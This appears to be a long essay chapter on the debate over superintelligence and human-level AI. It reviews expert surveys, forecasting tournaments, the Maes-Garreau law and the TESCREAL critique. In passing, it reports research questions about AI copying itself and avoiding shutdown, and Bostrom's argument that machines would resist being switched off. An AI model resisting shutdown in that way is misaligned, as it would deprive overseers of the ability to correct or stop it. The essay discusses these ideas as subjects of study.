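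He, too, limits who counts as an expert. He complains that people listen to web developers, psychologists and "professional atheists" on the safety of AI, and adds that most AI researchers are not experts on it either, just as an expert on cement does not necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. That is reasonable up to a point, but people who choose to specialise in the dangers of superintelligence have mostly decided already that the dangers are real, so his limits would leave the judging largely to those who agree with him.

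If researchers scoffed mainly because their field was weak, they should have stopped once it became rich. Many did, and by 2015 a large number were willing to sign a letter about making AI safe. Yet much of the abuse that Yampolskiy collected dates from years when companies were investing heavily in AI. Researchers in a rich field also have a reason to scoff, because they want to protect it from regulation. But an explanation that fits both a poor field and a rich one is hard to refute, and therefore not very informative. Motives also don't settle the argument, since a scientist may be anxious about funding and still be right that a forecast is absurd.

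### Dates within a lifetime

If believers are hoping to escape death, the dates they predict should fall within their own lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues wanted to copy their minds into computers and expected the technology to arrive shortly before they were likely to die. In 1993 she gave a talk about this in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea".

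Rodney Brooks, who worked with Maes at MIT, later described the talk in a book. He wrote that Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and that the date each person predicted matched the year he would turn seventy every time. Kevin Kelly reported in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on The Technium, that Maes did not keep the data, so nobody can check the result.

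Kelly turned the observation into a law, which he named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the lifetime of the person making them. With a researcher's help, he collected all the predictions of the singularity he could find. Half of them dated the singularity within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

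Kelly thought this supported the law, but the support is weak because only half of the predictions fit, not most. The assumption is also very generous, since a forty-year-old who might live to 100 satisfies the law with any date in the next sixty years. Kelly himself suggested an innocent explanation, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their deaths and so set their forecasts in a future they can picture.

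Stuart Armstrong, who had volunteers score Kurzweil's predictions, worked with Kaj Sotala to test the stricter claim that forecasters expect the technology to arrive at the very end of their lives. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) started from 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a human's. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or, if the forecaster gave probabilities, the year with even odds.

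For 55 of the predictions, the two researchers could estimate how long the forecaster would live, so they calculated the gap between the predicted year of AI and the expected year of death. If the law held, most gaps should have been close to zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, were within five years of zero in either direction. This is only slightly more than coincidence would produce, since about 17% would fall in that ten-year band if the gaps were spread evenly across sixty years.

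AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second test, on a later version of the same collection, which found a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' age and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI in the year of their own death, the correlation would be close to −1, because people of seventy would expect it far sooner than people of thirty. Older forecasters did expect AI sooner, but by so little that age was useless for predicting anyone's answer.

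These results count against wishful thinking as a major influence on forecasts of human-level AI, but they are much weaker evidence about forecasts of immortality. AI Impacts points out that a machine that matches people does not directly save anyone's life. Uploading might, so the law could still hold for forecasts of uploading. The only evidence that it does is Brooks's memory of a talk whose data are lost.

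Kurzweil's dates partly fit the suspicion that forecasters choose dates they can live to see, though one man's dates cannot establish a general rule. In 2006 he expected medicine to outpace ageing by about 2021, when he would be 73, and he now says 2032, when he would be 84. A healthy man of his generation can hope to reach both ages. But he would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, and in 1999 he put the merger of people and machines as late as 2099.

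Armstrong and Sotala did find a different bias, toward dates about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. A forecast of about twenty years makes the subject sound urgent, but the forecaster will probably have moved on or retired before anyone can prove him wrong. Kurzweil is an exception, because he has kept his date of 2029 while the time left has shrunk from thirty years to three.

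Wishes can also make people disbelieve. Yampolskiy quotes Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, as suggesting that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth, and that some will therefore reject the idea even if it is true. Nobody has tested this on sceptics the way Armstrong and Sotala tested the other claim on forecasters, but at least one sceptic, Douglas Hofstadter, plainly wanted the forecasts to be wrong.

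### One package, and the robots from the films

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, began trying in 2009 to get supporters and critics of the singularity to answer each other. He ran conference sessions in Barcelona and Munich, then helped to edit *Singularity Hypotheses*. In a 2016 report, he wrote that scientists often quarrel in public, but that critics of worries about AI had, more unusually, "delegitimised" the debate by giving the impression that there was nothing to discuss. He paid for the report himself and addressed it to policymakers, who he feared would do nothing.

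Eden put much of the blame on the use of "singularity" for both superintelligent machines, which people usually present as a warning, and the merger of humans with machines, which they usually present as a promise. He complained that *Ars Technica*, a respected technology site, had confused the two in an article meant to debunk myths about AI.

Bundling predictions like this makes it easy to reject too much. Suppose a reader in 2005 thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will match people by 2029, but only a 5% chance that nanobots will be working in people's brains by then. The chance of both is at most 5%. The reader is right to laugh at a book that predicts both, but wrong to dismiss the prediction about machines as well, since he gave it a 50% chance.

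Kurzweil himself presented the nanobots and the thinking machines as one forecast, so his critics did not misread him when they treated them that way. Hofstadter had complained of how hard it was to separate the good ideas from the nonsense. But the claims can be judged separately. The physicist Eric Chaisson, in a chapter that Eden considered a powerful counterargument, accepted that change is accelerating and that superintelligence will come. He denied only that its arrival would be a special break in history, arguing that on a cosmic scale it would matter no more than the earlier appearance of other complex systems.

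Eden also blamed films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, with their malevolent machines. Bostrom, like nearly everyone who writes seriously about the danger, rejected these plots. In his 2003 example, well-meaning programmers build a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips, and it turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Eden thought *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a careless beginner sets off magic he cannot stop, was a much better guide than films about killer robots.

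He accused critics of attacking the films instead of the hypotheses, and some of attributing the plots to writers who had disowned them. He cited a couple of articles as evidence but gave no count of how common the mistake was. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars does fit the accusation, since Ng said he did not worry about *evil* machines. But his point was that the problem was too far off to work on, which would apply equally to careless machines. Scientists also contributed to the confusion, since Stephen Hawking and his colleagues had used a Johnny Depp film to introduce their own warning.

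Eden was right that mockery and film plots had crowded out the argument, but he overstated how much the experts agreed. He wrote that they largely agreed on when human-level AI would arrive, although Armstrong and Sotala had found that experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. Eden also reported that none of the participants in his conference sessions in Barcelona thought the risks of AI should be ignored, but people who consider a subject nonsense rarely attend sessions about it.

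### Fear of the machines and fear of the believers

Bill Joy, Hinton and Bostrom feared that the forecast of superintelligence was true. Jaron Lanier was more afraid of what people would do because they believed it, and by 2025 Horgan was too. People who expect superintelligence will want research on controlling it, but those who think it is a fantasy will see that research as part of the problem, because it makes the fantasy respectable and attracts money to it. Both groups may want limits on AI companies.

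The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the fullest case for fearing the believers. Gebru runs DAIR, a research institute that, as TIME reports, also studies the poorly paid workers on whom AI companies depend. Torres once belonged to the movement they now attack. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs:

- transhumanism
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds
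- singularitarianism, the belief that superintelligence is coming fairly soon and that people should steer it
- rationalism, here meaning a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to reason better
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to find the ways of doing the most good
- longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, according to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023).

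Gebru and Torres (2024), writing in *First Monday*, ask why so many organisations are trying to build human-level AI, which they take to mean a system that can do any task. They trace the goal to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their account. Francis Galton founded the first wave of eugenics in the nineteenth century, and some twentieth-century eugenicists went on to develop transhumanism. A second wave followed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within a single generation, and the TESCREAL beliefs grew out of it. Gebru and Torres still see the old attitudes in the movement's preoccupation with IQ and in offensive remarks by leading figures.

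They list Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried among the billionaires who share these beliefs or the vision behind them. They argue that financial support from such billionaires has driven the race to build human-level AI, even though many of the engineers do not share these beliefs. In their view, those who promise paradise and those who warn of extinction belong to the same movement. They also argue that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as humanity's guardians while escaping blame for the harm they already do. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that the movement uses the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

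The link to eugenics is the weakest part of the argument. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist. But Galton, who founded eugenics, also gave statistics the ideas of correlation and regression, which opponents of eugenics routinely use. Offensive remarks by leading figures are better evidence of present attitudes, but a collection of quotations cannot show how common those attitudes are among thousands of people.

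Gebru and Torres's argument about testing does not depend on the genealogy. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what it has to carry. Nobody can list everything that a system sold for every purpose will have to do, so Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with defined uses instead. Companies do test general systems for particular dangers, but they cannot test them for every use that people will find. Building only systems with defined uses would now mean giving up more, however, since much of what AI achieved by 2026 came from systems that nobody had designed for one task.

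The beliefs also may not explain much of the race. They probably mattered at the start, when human-level AI had little commercial appeal and several founders and early donors came from these circles. Rivalry and the hope of profit are now enough to keep the race going. China's plan to lead the world in AI came more from national ambition than from the ideas of Californian transhumanists.

Some replies come from people who sympathise with the movement. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, concedes that the label "TESCREAL" is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks that delay will kill people, yet both assume that human minds are nothing special and that the future will soon become very strange. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting. But Brennan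 objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Torres denies this, and has written that the label does not cover an effective altruist who cares only about poverty or animal welfare.

Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Torres fears that longtermists will neglect climate change for the sake of people who do not yet exist. But the philosopher Toby Ord, a longtermist, puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks that figure alone should make a longtermist seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists think AI is even more dangerous, so they do not campaign for a ban. Anyone who expected AI to kill everyone within thirty years would put that danger first, whatever their philosophy.

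That answers much of the criticism of the philosophy, but less of the criticism about power. Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, committed an enormous fraud. Brennan fairly replies that the movement condemned it and that every large movement contains some wrongdoers. But when a few rich people pay for most of a movement's work, one of them can do far more damage than an ordinary member. People who sincerely believe they are saving the world may also be slow to recognize the harm their efforts do to others.

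The two sides come close to agreeing on restricting AI. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for wanting a treaty against advanced AI that countries would enforce with military strikes if necessary. But Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan asks how anyone could enforce that without some threat of force.

James Hughes, who directs a transhumanist institute, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object to the TESCREAL argument from the political left. In an essay, they call it a conspiracy theory and say that Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing of each belief. They also complain that wholesale condemnation has discouraged all thinking about humanity's future, just when new technologies make it urgent. They made the case again in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL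 Ideology*, applies Gebru and Torres's method of discrediting ideas by their ancestry to the pair's own language about false paradises, which it traces to twentieth-century theology.

People on both sides of this dispute have explained their opponents' views by motive or temperament. Fisher and Severini report that Andreessen has described people who warn about AI as either naive or "self-interested opportunists". Hinton, more kindly, attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said that he himself was "mildly depressed".

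### What the ridicule did

Ridicule can filter out errors only if people mock false claims more than true ones. Much of the ridicule targeted Kurzweil's whole programme. Mitch Kapor, for example, mocked the predictions of thinking machines and of living forever together as "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people". The people who found actual mistakes did so by checking the claims. Theodore Modis examined where the historical milestones came from, Armstrong's volunteers scored the forecasts one by one, and demographers calculated how far death rates would have to fall.

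The jokes did not make forecasters more careful either. The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that those who explained everything with one big idea generally did badly. The poor forecasters rarely examined their past errors, and often used a few correct predictions to promote their next ones. A joke gives such forecasters nothing specific to correct, and Kurzweil could answer, often with good reason, that his critics had not read him.

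Ridicule may still have served people who had no time to check the claims. Those who laughed at promises of immortality have been right every time so far. A reader who laughed in 1999 at the prediction that life expectancy would reach 120 by 2029 has lost nothing. The same habit served people badly when they applied it to AI, where the scoffers' expertise helped less than it seemed to. Armstrong and Sotala list conditions under which experts tend to judge well, such as repeated tasks, problems they can break into parts and, above all, quick feedback. Sceptics and believers had almost none of these when they forecast human-level AI.

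It is harder to say whether ridicule delayed useful work, because nobody can count unwritten papers. David Chalmers complained of academic resistance, and some readers hoped his 2010 paper would free interested junior academics who felt they lacked permission to publish on the subject. These anecdotes, along with those of researchers who worried about their funding, suggest that scholars felt pressure, but they do not show how many avoided the subject.

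Starting work on controlling AI earlier might not have produced much. Before 2012 nobody knew that deep learning would lead to the most capable systems, so the work would have concerned imaginary machines, as Ng's objection implies. But universities would have trained more people who could turn to the real systems when they arrived, so the delay, if there was one, probably reduced the number of trained people more than it held back results.

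Mockery had a clearer effect on vocabulary. Fisher and Severini describe how others who expected AI to transform the world stopped using the movement's language because Kurzweil's version sounded mystical. They doubt that these people also gave up the movement's assumptions. The change still did some good, because writers who cannot appeal to destiny have to give arguments that others can examine.

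Ridicule may also have shaped who studied the subject. The people who most feared looking foolish had good reason to stay away, leaving those who didn't care about ridicule or had already made up their minds. With little public money, they depended on a few rich donors who shared their beliefs. Gebru and Torres now cite those donors as grounds for suspicion. No one has measured this effect, but if more universities had taken up the subject in 2000, more of the people working on it today might have no stake in the answer.

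## Why experts disagree

Nick Bostrom took his dates for human-level AI from a survey of experts, and people on all sides have quoted such surveys since. The typical AI researcher has usually named a year between 2040 and the early 2060s for when machines will be able to do most or all human work, but individual answers range from a few years away to never. Some of this spread comes from how pollsters chose their respondents and worded their questions. The rest is real disagreement, which barely shrank when researchers brought sceptics and worried experts together for weeks of discussion.

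### What the surveys asked

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They chose four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on human-level AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the terms "human-level" and "singularity", which might have put people off.

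The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The most-cited authors put the 50% date at 2050. The groups differed more about the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the most-cited authors put at 8% on average and the participants in the Oxford conferences put at 24%.

Most respondents did not foresee the method that would succeed. They could choose several approaches, and 48% picked cognitive science. Only 40% picked neural networks, which had just won the ImageNet contest. Nearly half of the Oxford group picked emulating a whole brain, the approach closest to Kurzweil's, but none of the most-cited authors did.

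Only 31% of those invited replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at one of the conferences, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If other people who thought the question silly also stayed away, the results lean towards believers. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied to answer, but only three did, too few to show whether this had happened. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had helped to run.

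In a poll at a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said in more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. In Müller and Bostrom's later survey, only 4% said that the odds of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50%. Their question set an easier standard, but some of the difference probably comes from who was willing to answer.

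Katja Grace of AI Impacts reduced this problem by sending survey invitations to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever they thought of the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares three such surveys. The surveys also used a stricter standard, under which machines must do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Some respondents were asked when machines would meet that standard, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought each had an even chance of happening.

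| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in 2023 researchers predicted that machines would reach the second goal 69 years after the first. Before answering the question about all jobs, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific difficult jobs may have made the automation of all jobs seem further away.

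Forecasts also depend on the format of the answers. Grace and her colleagues asked half the respondents to name the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely it was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and those answers implied 34 years. A single date quoted from these surveys therefore reflects the wording of the question as well as the researchers' opinion.

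Comparisons between years are more reliable because the wording of the questions stayed the same. The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months around ChatGPT's release.

About 15% of those invited took part in the 2023 survey. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the results, one critic doubted that such a broad group could all be experts. Another commenter answered that they were experts in machine learning and nobody had claimed they were experts in risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method partly by comparing it with a larger survey with a 4% response rate. Grace and colleagues also found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics they could check, but it cannot show whether people who found the subject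 ridiculous ignored the invitation.

The 2023 respondents disagreed about danger, and many held mixed views themselves. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. But they gave only a 10% chance that machines would far surpass people in every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

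In March 2025 the AAAI, whose 2009 panel had been sceptical, published another panel's report, which included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Among respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. The question concerned a method and set no date, so a respondent could give that answer and still expect a new approach to produce human-level AI within ten years. The term "current approaches" was also unclear, because companies were already using new methods to train language models to reason through problems.

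### The Etzioni poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who thought Bostrom's fears exaggerated, asked the fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied, 41% of those he asked:

- within 10 years: 0%
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article appeared under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

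The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence as evidence that experts were not worried. Dafoe and Russell also argued that Bostrom's book was influential because it explained the danger, not because of its survey.

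The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Etzioni's results were similar to Müller and Bostrom's. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and then even odds of superintelligence within another thirty years. That is consistent with Etzioni's results, because someone who expected superintelligence in about 2080 would have had to choose "more than 25 years" in his poll, as would someone who expected it in the year 3000. Etzioni also did not ask about danger, whereas the most-cited authors gave an average chance of 21% to a bad or extremely bad outcome.

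Etzioni apologised, and the magazine's editors printed his response under the reply. His poll was still a fair correction to the belief that the field expected superintelligence soon, since a quarter of the fellows said it would never come. But the answer "more than 25 years" is about timing, and people could give it whether or not they were worried about superintelligence.

### Three questions behind the argument

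Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI will soon remake society, and sceptics, who doubt it. In their view the two camps disagree mainly about history and philosophy, so technical knowledge cannot decide between them. If Fisher and Severini are right, better surveys would not end the dispute. They identify three questions that everyone in the debate has to answer, knowingly or not.

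Experts disagree first about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, and whether anyone could tell. John Searle and Colin McGinn doubted it on philosophical grounds. A more practical difficulty is the "frame problem" of how a machine can identify what matters in a situation without checking an endless list of facts. A person who moves a cup, for example, does not consider whether the walls have changed colour.

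Experts also disagree about how far ahead anyone can reasonably predict. Kurzweil and Theodore Modis both drew their curves through centuries of history, though they disagreed about whether growth follows an exponential or an S-curve. Margaret Boden, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, doubted that such long forecasts were worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

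Third, experts disagree about what shape progress takes. Fisher and Severini describe progress as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up everything depending on them. Progress explodes if innovations come faster than bottlenecks, stays steady if they keep pace and stagnates if they fall behind. As evidence for stagnation, they cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years. At that rate, a country must double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.5% a year, to keep progressing at the same pace.

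Bloom's finding is not clear evidence against an explosion. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but if AI can do the research, a company could double its number of researchers by buying more computers. Research effort could then grow much faster than 5.5% a year. Work that needs laboratories, patients or factories would still face the old bottlenecks.

Events since 2022 fit only part of Fisher and Severini's analysis, which was published in January 2025. Many forecasts changed after a new product appeared, which would be surprising if the dispute were mainly philosophical. The researchers' date for machines doing every task moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Scott Aaronson all changed their forecasts after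 seeing what language models could do, and none did so because he had adopted Kurzweil's theory of history.

Evidence has also settled some claims that Fisher and Severini treat as open. They quote Acemoglu's argument that a system that learns from people will not outperform them, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 refute it. They also mention the fear that models would deteriorate once much of their training data came from other models, but models kept improving.

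Their thesis better fits forecasts of what happens after machines match people. Nobody has observed that, so forecasters must rely on analogies and on their sense of how quickly the world changes. Fisher and Severini add that such a forecast can help fulfil itself, because companies and governments that think human-level AI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first.

### Sceptics and worried experts in discussion

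The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has tried to find out what would change people's minds. Tetlock is known for identifying "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. In 2022 the institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

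Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. They attribute this to people looking for evidence that confirms their opinions when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

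A smaller study in April and May 2023 gave the two sides more chance to understand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried group. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert spent 31.

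The sceptics and the worried group estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though the sceptics had little to do with that. In a note to the study, the Forecasting Research Institute explains that three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after GPT-4.

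Both groups agreed that machines could become very capable. They gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Fisher and Severini's question about non-biological intelligence therefore explains almost none of this dispute. The groups' estimates of the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years were also similar, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried experts.

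The worried experts and the sceptics disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried expert said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried experts were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, but the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system.

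The organisers asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In their example of an informative question, a sceptic starts at 1% and moves to about 3.4% after bad news or about 0.4% after good news. The bad news would make the sceptic about three times as worried, but still far from agreeing with someone at 20%.

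Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may reflect conformity, but the institute thinks it more likely that participants would see a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence.

In a forum discussion of the study, one reader argued that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, the argument is probably not good enough. This is reasonable, but those people earned their records mostly by forecasting elections, wars and prices. Superforecasters did worse than specialists on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 predictions from the 2022 tournament. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Across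 four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

That does not prove the worried experts right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and participants who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about the long run than those who did badly. Both groups also overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air and making cheap hydrogen, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

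Wording also affects these estimates. A 2025 forum post on a "major flaw" in the institute's surveys cited an earlier study in which people gave very different estimates of the chance of extinction when they answered as "1 in X" rather than as a percentage. Few people have practice distinguishing a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance, so a sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is less precise than it looks.

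### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Many people who worry about superintelligence think the sceptics have not read enough. Yampolskiy lists ignorance of the literature among the causes of scepticism, along with financial interest and having seen only weak versions of the arguments. Severin Field tested part of this idea in a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, "Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?" Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would lead a machine to resist being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

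People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and those who find it absurd have little reason to learn its vocabulary, so Field's result does not show that learning the arguments makes people worry. The sceptics in the 2023 study put in more than twice as many hours as the worried experts and could summarise the other side's case well, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

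Arguments about AI risk have not had a large effect in experiments with the public either. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* summarises a study of about 570 people. When participants read only arguments that AI is dangerous, their estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3%. When they also read counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them.

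*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports estimates from 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard in March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if AI development continued unimpeded was 70%. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, so the result is weak evidence of how others would respond to it.

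### The forecasts of 2026

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The experts take the task seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Many have nevertheless underestimated AI. In September 2026 AI solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Problem. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most confident quarter of the panel had put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81%, and the least confident quarter at 30%.

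The panel was also too cautious about programming. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a very hard coding test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that an OpenAI model scored 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed.

The panel's opinion has changed slowly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May. It asked how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI existed. If that happened, the median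 expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Smaller groups that specialise in forecasting AI have moved much further. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, known for a scenario called "AI 2027", collected forecasts that gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every mental task, according to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published on 10 November 2026, every author thought it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Before the update, even the author with the earliest date had given only even odds of this before 2029. The update also put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The same month, Nextgov/FCW reported in "'I was seriously wrong'" that another forecasting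 group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The two groups clearly expect different futures, but definitions explain part of the gap between 2028 and 2050. The institute's panel forecast when AI could outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel had to agree that such AI existed. A single occupation that was hard to automate could delay that for years. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical breakthroughs, so it may predict earlier dates next time.

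The AI Futures Project's main evidence is its estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. This is more relevant than a good test score because faster research is the first step in Good's intelligence explosion. But it is an estimate for only one company, and Drew McDermott's objection that successive improvements may shrink still applies.

A good recent forecasting record does not settle who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected it by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted 2025's progress slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI's example of someone who expects it later is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that human-level AI is several decades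 away.

Others who still dissent include John Quiggin, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to forecasts of how fast society will change, so they could accept that AI will replace the best AI researchers in 2027.
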